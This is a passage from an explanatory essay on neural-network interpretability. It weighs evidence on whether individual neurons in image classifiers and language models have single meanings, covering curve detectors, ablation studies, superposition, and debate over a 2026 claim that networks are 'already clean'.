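Each of the top 15 images therefore matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but the 15 are so few that a description based on them covers only about a four-hundredth of what the channel does. The measure adds up changes of either sign, so some of the effect on weakly activating images may be small shifts that serve no purpose. Even so, some channels respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

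Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people can often understand a neuron's highest activations but soon struggle when the test covers more of its range. This limits what Borowski's 92% result can show.

A researcher can also sort images by their activation along any direction. But a direction's activation can be negative, and it has no natural boundary between active and inactive like the one ReLU gives each neuron at zero. The researcher has to choose a threshold or learn one, as a sparse autoencoder does. The 55% measure also doesn't work for a direction, because positive and negative activations cancel.

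### What keeps a neuron silent

A neuron can also respond to the absence of something. Suppose it has a positive weight from a detector of dogs' legs and a negative weight from a detector of one breed's snout. It will be most active on images of dogs' legs without that snout. Its top images can't reveal the negative weight, because the snout doesn't appear in them.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real classifiers do this. The researchers took the 100 images that most activated each channel near the end of a network and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patch that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03, so the drop comes mostly from the content of the patch and not from the pasting.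 The effect was much smaller in a vision transformer. The researchers also examined the suppressing patches by eye, and in several channels these showed breeds similar to the one that excited the channel, such as a Leonberger for a channel important for Border Collies.

Finding such patches requires looking at the neuron's value before ReLU. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue that the images with the most negative values are a poor guide, because ReLU sets slightly and strongly negative values alike to zero. In an experiment, people learned to predict a unit's most negative images from its top images for units in the first layer of InceptionV1, but not for units in later layers. Hamblin and colleagues prefer images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time, because in these images the negative weights prevent a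 response that would otherwise occur. For neuron 379, some of these images contain a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. The pasting experiment also meets this standard, because it adds the patch to images that already excite the channel.

A direction would pass the pasting test too easily. About half the entries of a random direction are negative, so anything that excites those neurons lowers the direction's activation. The images that activate a direction least are the ones that activate the opposite direction most.

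### Synthetic stimuli

Photographs rarely differ in just one respect, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves. Some of these simple drawings activated curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons responded only near their preferred orientation, but they did so across a wide range of radii and mostly regardless of colour and brightness.

A neuron that responds to any shape at the right angle might give similar results, so they also tried sharp corners. Neuron 379 responded when either side of the corner lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. The response grew as they gradually rounded the corner. The drawings also revealed a weakness. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

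This test works on directions without any change. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* ran it on directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from part of mixed3b. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded at orientations that no single neuron covered. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations into three main directions, one for each curve and one for both together. With a stronger penalty on activity, the combined direction weakened and the other two grew, which suggests that the combined direction was partly a product of the autoencoder's settings. These are selected examples, and Liv Gorton, who wrote the paper, did not set out to show how common they are, but they show that a direction can pass the same test as the best-studied neurons.

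A curly coat is harder to draw than a curve, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make the test pictures. The method groups the images that activate a neuron most, proposes concepts for each group, generates new pictures of each concept, and counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" passed this test, compared with 26% for "small round beards", though both concepts came from the neuron's top images.

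Across ResNet-50, the method's concepts averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods tested. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which drops concepts below the initial average before computing the final one. Without that step the score was 73%, and even this version leaves out neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out from their typical ones. The generated pictures can also contain more than the concept. For example, a picture of a curly coat will usually show a whole dog. To tell whether a neuron responds to the coat or the dog, one would also have to generate pictures of smooth-coated dogs.

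The method could test any direction, since every direction has a top 1% of images. Ji and colleagues did not try random ones, so it's unclear how often a random direction would pass.

### Incoming weights

A neuron's incoming weights w and bias b describe everything that can make it respond, including things that never occur in the test images.

For the curve detectors, these weights come from simpler curve detectors in the layer below mixed3b, each of which feeds into a full detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause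 of activation in these weights, though they don't understand the role of many small ones. Their reading is also slightly approximate, because it merges two steps of the network and ignores a ReLU between them.

We can also use the weights to resolve the question about the clocks. A neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum, so we can calculate exactly how much each part of a photograph contributed to it. For neuron 379, the contributions came from the curves in the images.

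In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) put their understanding to a harder test by building curve detectors with weights set by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals do, across a range of radii and orientations. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, this took around 50,000 parameters, and the person who set them did not look at the original weights. The hand-built neurons handled colours and textures less well than the originals, so the account explains how the neurons detect curves better than it explains how they ignore everything else.

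Nothing comparable exists for a direction after the activation function. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) again, and let s₁ and s₂ be the two neurons' sums before ReLU. The direction's activation is

0.6 · ReLU(s₁) + 0.8 · ReLU(s₂).

If both sums are positive, this equals 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. If only s₁ is positive, it equals 0.6s₁, and if only s₂ is, it equals 0.8s₂. The weights that link the direction to the layer below therefore depend on which neurons are active. Two neurons allow four combinations of active and inactive, and 256 neurons allow up to 2²⁵⁶. Unless the neurons duplicate one another, no single weighted sum followed by a threshold gives the same result.

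One could instead mix the sums before ReLU. That mixture has a single list of weights, 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, and a single bias, but the network never applies a threshold to it or passes it to later layers. The formula that Olah and colleagues give for the weight between two directions has this limitation for the direction that receives the input.

Several methods can partly substitute for reading a single neuron's weights. For any one picture, the set of active neurons is fixed, so one can trace what contributed to a direction's activation on that picture. If the direction mixes only two or three neurons, one can read each neuron's weights separately. A sparse autoencoder gives every learned direction its own weights and threshold, but the network does not use them. If a neuron in the next layer computes the same mixture and applies a threshold, one can examine that neuron's weights instead.

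Even for a neuron, the largest weights are not always the most important. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results concern connections, not whole units. They ranked the weights of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet by size and by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with about 10% if the rankings were unrelated.

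The large weights clearly do matter as a group. Some ways of disturbing the top tenth lowered accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for the same number of random weights. Chen and colleagues also removed the top tenth and retrained the rest, and accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Nearly all of this lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. So a circuit drawn from only the strongest connections can include some that hardly matter and leave out others that matter more.

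### Outgoing weights

Outgoing weights show which later neurons a neuron can influence, and whether it raises or lowers their activation. The curve detectors feed into neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and Olah and colleagues report that these later neurons use the curve detectors as expected. For example, a circle detector should have positive weights from curve detectors whose orientations match the circle's edge at each point around it.

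A direction also has outgoing weights, which can be calculated exactly. If a later neuron has weights of 2 and −1 from neurons 1 and 2, its weight from v is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. These weights can be calculated even for a meaningless direction, so they are evidence of meaning only if the later neurons with the largest weights form a sensible group. If the directions under study overlap, their effects can't simply be added up, because some activity would be counted more than once.

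A weight also doesn't show how much a neuron affects the final answer on a particular image. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for each channel of ResNet-50 by following its influence through all the later layers. They found that a very active channel could lower the score of the winning class, and that on any given image, fewer channels contributed substantially to the answer than were active.

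### Ablation

Setting a neuron to zero is the most direct test of whether the network relies on it. The equivalent for an arbitrary direction v is to subtract the activation vector's component along v, which turns h into h − (h · v)v. On picture B, whose activation vector is (4, 0), this leaves (2.56, −1.92). A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so the later layers receive an input that never occurred in training, which may partly explain any loss of accuracy. Setting a ReLU neuron to zero is safer because the neuron often outputs zero anyway, though the combination with the other neurons' values may still be unusual.

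Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether neurons with a clear preference matter more than others. They measured class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. The result is 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike and 1 for one that responds to a single class. Then they removed neurons one at a time from three networks. In a small network trained on MNIST, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective channels tended to matter less (−0.428), and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet they mattered no more than the rest.

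They also tested random directions, but only together, by adding noise to all the neurons at once. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels were more sensitive both to this noise and to the removal of neurons. These results don't show whether removing a neuron does more damage than removing a random direction.

Later work narrowed the finding about selectivity. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit barely changes average accuracy, but finds that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity predicts this loss reasonably well. A unit that matters only for ski resorts can hardly affect an average over hundreds of categories. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) also looks at the worst-affected class and reports a weaker relationship between selectivity and lost accuracy,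 with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The results of Morcos and colleagues are therefore no longer enough to conclude that selective neurons don't matter, though selectivity alone is still poor evidence that a particular neuron does.

Removing one neuron can also have little effect because others carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study that confirmed the original result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many units were removed together. They attribute the difference to redundancy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removing units can only show what a trained network uses, not what it needed in order to learn, so its experiments changed the training instead.

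Melander and colleagues dealt with redundancy by removing groups of channels. They trained an autoencoder to find sets of channels that tend to contribute to the network's answers together, then picked the sets most closely tied to each class. Removing the 2% of channels most important for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels gave a network that could recognise black widows and little else. When they chose channels in the same way from activations instead of contributions, they had to remove more of them to get the same effect. Like a direction, each set is a mixture of channels, but setting whole channels to zero avoids the impossible negative values that subtracting a direction can create.

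The seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors make a strong case that neuron 379 detects curves and that later neurons use it to build more complex shapes. But none of them measures how accuracy changes when a curve detector is removed, so they don't show how much InceptionV1 needs neuron 379 to classify photographs. Removing it alone might not show this either, because the same layer has nine other curve detectors.

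## Neurons that respond to several things

Nearly everything that strongly excites neuron 379 contains a curve. Neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, is harder to name because it responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Feature Visualization* showed it in 2017 as a neuron for cats, foxes and car bodies, and Olah and colleagues later made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In*.

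ReLU acts on neuron 55 separately, just as it does on neuron 379, so its axis is equally special. The argument from activation functions gives us a reason to expect features to lie on neuron axes, but it doesn't limit each axis to one feature. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes the usual view, which was that cats and cars share no underlying feature and this neuron just happened to respond to both. If so, anyone who saw only cats among its top images would mislabel it, and removing it to test how the network recognises cats would also disrupt how the network processes cars.

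### A car feature spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit, a group of neurons and the weights between them, that seemed to show how such neurons arise. It begins with a neuron in the layer mixed4c that detects cars. As expected for a car detector, its incoming weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its filter, for wheels in the lower part, and for car bodies.

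This neuron connects strongly to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, although that layer could have used it to build a better car detector. Olah and colleagues suggested that the next layer represents a car as a combination of these dog neurons, which they called superposition. This would leave more neurons free for other features, and later layers could still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same part of a picture.

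### When sharing neurons reduces errors

A toy example shows how such a combination could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features: terriers, poodles and cars. Terriers activate neuron 1, poodles activate neuron 2, and cars activate both. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, three neurons in the next layer can read the features out as

terrier = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), poodle = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), car = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

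| Present in the picture | h₁ | h₂ | Terrier readout | Poodle readout | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The readouts are right whenever at most one feature is present. A terrier next to a poodle, however, looks exactly like a car.

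Whether sharing neurons is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared errors of the three readouts then add up to 5p² + p³ on average. The alternative is to give terriers and poodles a neuron each and drop cars. The next layer's best output for cars is then always p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present half the time, sharing gives a much larger error, 1.375 against 0.25. If each is present 1% of the time, sharing gives an error about 20 times smaller, 0.0005 against 0.0099. The errors are equal when p is about 16%.

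A feature is sparse if it is usually absent. Most things a classifier recognises are sparse; few image patches show a poodle, for example. In the example above, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are privileged, and the terrier and poodle features lie along them. Yet both neurons are polysemantic, because each also responds to cars. Neurons can therefore be polysemantic even when their basis is privileged.

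In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to test whether gradient descent reaches such arrangements. One network compressed five features of decreasing importance into two dimensions and then reconstructed them, with a ReLU only at the output. When all the features were always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 also produces a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its neighbours. A negative bias before the output ReLU can remove much of that signal.

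The two-dimensional layer in this network had no activation function, so its axes were not special. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values had a ReLU in the corresponding layer, and each neuron represented a single feature when features were often present. As the features became rarer, some neurons represented several, and at the highest sparsity nearly all did. This limits premise 3 of the argument from activation functions. A network can most easily apply a threshold to a feature that has its own axis, but when useful features outnumber neurons, the network can do better by having features share axes than by leaving some out.

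These networks show that superposition can happen, but they don't show that neuron 55 is an example of it. Elhage and colleagues generated most of the networks' artificial features independently, so no broader category could cover two of them. Real features can share a category, so a network that runs out of neurons for dog breeds can instead use one neuron for dogs in general.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not show why it is polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things, from superposition, the explanation that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with 256 neurons could represent 256 features along perpendicular directions without superposition. But if those directions lay away from the neuron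 axes, nearly every neuron would respond to many of the features.

### Neuron 55 as a V-shape detector

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, rejected that paper's account of both the neuron and the circuit. The essay describes months of studying neurons in image and language models at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its main claim is that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

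*I Can See Everything*, a survey of reactions to the essay, quotes passages in which Cammarata looked again at the familiar grid of cats and cars, asked himself for a few seconds what one thing they might show, and saw a V. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car narrows when seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it but a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

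These examples are better evidence than the cats and cars, which fit both readings. A V-shape detector should respond to the corner of a pool table, but a neuron for cats and cars should not. How much this supports the new reading depends on how Cammarata found the pool table. If the response was predicted before anyone checked the activation, it was a test the V-shape reading could have failed, but if the pool table came from the neuron's own top images, it helped suggest the reading and can't also confirm it. Drawings like those used on the curve detectors would settle much of this. One could vary the angle of a bare V, round off its point, and compare the neuron's responses with its response to a cat's face whose outline is round. The V-shape reading also needs to account for the cat legs.

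Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* also reports that the essay was revised on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim, because a neuron that responds to Vs mainly when they belong to cats or cars would be detecting two kinds of object that happen to resemble each other, rather than the V shape in general.

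The objection to the car circuit is about outgoing weights, because if the dog neurons together encode a car, something later in the network has to decode it. In the toy example, the neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) does this by adding the activations of the two dog neurons and applying a threshold that neither can reach alone. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 decodes the combination. The essay adds that the circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In* and that its author knows of no other published example.

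If no later neuron uses the dog neurons' response to cars to detect cars, that response is not a code for cars. Cammarata attributes it to ordinary generalisation. According to the essay, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and it would make sense for a neuron that detects objects facing left, for example, to receive positive weights from both a car detector and a dog detector. Finding no later neuron that uses the dog neurons to detect cars is strong evidence against the simple version of superposition, in which one later neuron recovers the car. It is weaker evidence against a version in which many later neurons each recover a little of it, because no single neuron's weights would then look like a car readout.

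### What changed in the last layer

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to support superposition even more strongly, because researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in it. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers learn poorly. The essay reports that when the model adopts ordinary improvements from later networks, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

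A shortage of neurons can't easily explain why the old layer was harder to read. The retrained network had no more neurons than before and learned from the same pictures, so if the old layer mixed features because it had too many for its neurons, the new one should have mixed them too. Some features may still share neurons in the new layer.

The figure of 99–100% is weaker evidence about whether neurons differ from other directions. Clusters of similar pictures are probably tightest in the last layer, so random directions there might look easy to interpret too. Scoring the axes of a random rotation alongside the neurons would show how much the figure depends on the neuron axes.

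Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If the small networks had used superposition to make up for having fewer neurons, their neurons should have combined more unrelated things. The toy networks with independent features had no broader categories to use.

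### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons respond to several things that don't share an overlooked shape. For many of these, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

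The V-shape neuron and the "diy" neuron challenge superposition in different ways. If the V-shape reading is right, one description covers everything neuron 55 responds to, and earlier observers missed it. No single description covers the things the "diy" neuron responds to, which form a chain where each resembles only its neighbours.

Superposition predicts that features sharing a neuron will tend to be ones that rarely occur together, and that many different pairings would work almost equally well, whereas recursive generalisation predicts that the features will be related. Retraining a network from different random weights would help to decide between the two explanations. If cats could share a neuron equally well with any of 1,000 other features, the same pairing would appear in about one in 1,000 retrained networks. If cats share a neuron with car fronts because of their shape, that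 pairing should recur much more often.

Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy late layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons through training. These neurons had come to respond to subjects related to the ones they already responded to, rather than to unrelated ones. However, a person who looks for a link between two subjects can usually find one, which weakens this evidence. It would help to have judges rate how related the subjects are without knowing which pairs came from the same neuron.

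Some links between the things a neuron responds to are real but hard to see. *I Can See Everything* quotes the case of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded text in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The strings turned out to be "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated. Anyone can check this by decoding the strings, which makes it more convincing than an explanation that rests on a viewer's sense of resemblance.

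### How loosely to define "one meaning"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too broad in what it treats as a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The essay openly uses a broad definition. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", arguing that the meanings occur together because they are similar from the network's point of view. Another passage, quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, calls monosemanticity (having exactly one meaning) "almost the wrong question". On this view, it matters more what the neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks.

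A broader definition raises the prior, since more neurons satisfy it, but it also makes the test easier for the neurons that don't. The earlier example gave a neuron a prior of 0.5 and a coherent row of images a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that 80% of neurons satisfy the looser definition, and that a viewer who may name any link between the images finds one for 95% of those neurons but also for 76% of the rest:

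| | Exactly one meaning | One meaning or a few related ones |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for a neuron | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of passing if the neuron fits the definition | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of passing if it does not | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3 | 1.25 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The final probability is higher under the looser definition, but passing the test barely raises it. A high pass rate is also less informative. With these numbers, about 91% of neurons would pass. If only half of them satisfied the definition, 86% would still pass, and if none did, 76% would. A survey that found a 90% pass rate could therefore hardly distinguish a network where most neurons are clean from one where half are.

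These rates are invented, and a careful investigation with experiments should have far fewer false passes than a glance at a row of images. But people easily underestimate how often the items on a list have something in common. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to the essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, and explains that Italy makes them all. Italy makes so many things that the same would be true of many random lists.

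The looser definition also makes it easier for random directions to qualify. A direction whose top images are five snouts and two flowers fails a test for exactly one meaning, but it might pass one that allows a few grouped meanings. A survey that scores only neurons can't show whether the looser definition has narrowed the gap between neurons and other directions.

A broad label also predicts less. Suppose cats, foxes and car fronts each appear in 1% of pictures, and never together. The label "cat" then implies that the neuron should be silent on 99% of pictures, while "cat, fox or car front" implies silence on only 97%. A label like "pointed things" might cover a fifth of all photographs, and showing that it is right would then take many photographs without points. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing neurons in language models, starts from the same problem: forcing a single description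 on a neuron tends to produce a vague generalisation that misses the neuron's particular patterns of activation.

A neuron with several related meanings can still be useful to researchers. If the network processes the meanings alike, grouping them may describe its workings better than separating them. But researchers have to show that later neurons respond in the same way whichever member of the group is present, because a person's feeling that the members belong together is not enough evidence.

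Nanda's second worry would remain even with a better definition. According to Hindustan Times, the worry is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but have no guarantee that the picture is complete, because the neuron's role can change when it is active together with others.

### Why the scores in language models rose

The strongest evidence against treating single neurons as meaningful came from language models. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI, including Cammarata, had one model describe another model's neurons and then predict each neuron's activations from its description. By the most generous measure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0,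 meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The median for features learned by a sparse autoencoder was 12.

Cammarata's preliminary survey of a modern model, Qwen3-32B, gives a very different picture. It estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons of most recent language models output

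SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the input, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the output is about −7.9, so these neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Both the SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, so the argument from activation functions still applies. But a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles, though a stricter count would call it polysemantic.

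The jump from 1.7% to 90% involves different models, tools and definitions, and *I Can See Everything* warns against reading it as a like-for-like improvement. A recount of GPT-2 XL gives a better comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the entire rise from 1.7% to about 70% comes from how researchers examine neurons and what they count as success.

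How much each contributes is unclear. Better tools explain some of it. The tool behind one of Cammarata's surveys used only the text before a word. It therefore reported unrelated jobs for a neuron associated with the Titanic, which was often detecting that "boat" came next. The definition must also explain some of it, because the 2023 measure required a description to predict how strongly the neuron was active, and a neuron can have one main job without meeting that requirement. Cammarata notes that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and treats the number as a rough guide.

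### Sparse circuits and a test of the privileged basis

Other studies have asked whether neurons are convenient units for explaining a model's behaviour, which does not depend on anyone's idea of a single meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted how many components of Llama 3.1 8B are needed to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the components by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average values. The score for what remained was

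faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing kept) / (full model's preference − preference with nothing kept).

If the full model scores "does" 5 points above the alternative, the circuit alone scores it 4.5 points above, and a model with nothing kept scores the two equally, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should eliminate the difference.

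With a good ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. That count treats the same neuron at two words as two, and the model has about 459,000 such neurons. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had developed because they thought neurons responded to too many different things to be useful.

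Arora and colleagues also made a comparison that bears on activation functions. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Those outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' activations, and no element-wise function is applied to them before they are added to the residual stream. They suggest that neurons give smaller circuits because their axes are privileged. Both sets of axes come from the same layers of the same model, so this comparison avoids the differences in data and training that complicate comparisons between vision and language models.

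A rotation test would repeat the count after randomly rotating the neurons' own activations, which would isolate the effect of the axes. Comparing neurons with output coordinates doesn't isolate it, because there are fewer output coordinates than neurons, and each one mixes thousands of neurons, so it would be a poor unit for any computation that depends on a few of them. A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning, since a neuron could help with plural verbs in these sentences and do something unrelated in a recipe.

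### How many roles a neuron has

In November 2026, in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues examined the roles of neurons across many texts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, positive ones above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd.

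This helps to justify descriptions based on strong activations, at least in this model, but it may not apply to image classifiers. Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50, the most activating tenth of images accounted for only 31% of a channel's effect.

They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles, which they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for "Colorado" had a rare second mode for "tornado". Grouping by role avoids some of the trouble with loose definitions, because it relies on connections inside the model rather than on whether a reader thinks the texts are related. But someone still has to decide how different two roles must be to count as separate modes.

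The study includes random-direction baselines for this reason. A mixture of four neurons with one mode each should have about four modes. If a method finds only one or two in such mixtures, it merges modes too readily, and a low count for neurons would be weak evidence that they have few modes.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a lenient test, because a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, so even an overly broad description would pass. In a harder test, they removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, and repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what strong activations do.

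Removing weak activations raises loss only slightly, which may make large models seem simpler than they are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, fully explaining one prediction would involve far more neurons in a larger model.

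### What a neuron adds to the output

Whether a neuron seems polysemantic can also depend on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it does. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of a Gospel. The topics are largely unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

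Because the vector is fixed, a neuron that represented two unrelated concepts, as superposition suggests, would tend to add both whenever it was active. Other neurons would then have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that each fact is spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

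The 1% figure is a count of cases, not neurons, and it measures something different from the 90% of poles with one main function. The "John" neuron is polysemantic by the usual input-based definition. The 1% figure also depends on the method used to translate vectors into concepts, which might report only the more obvious of two concepts. One could check this by adding the output vectors of two unrelated neurons and seeing how often the method finds both concepts. If it often missed one, the true rate would be higher than 1%.

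The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A direction fitted to labels can therefore be a better detector than single neurons, even where those neurons are easy to interpret. Adding the chosen neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.
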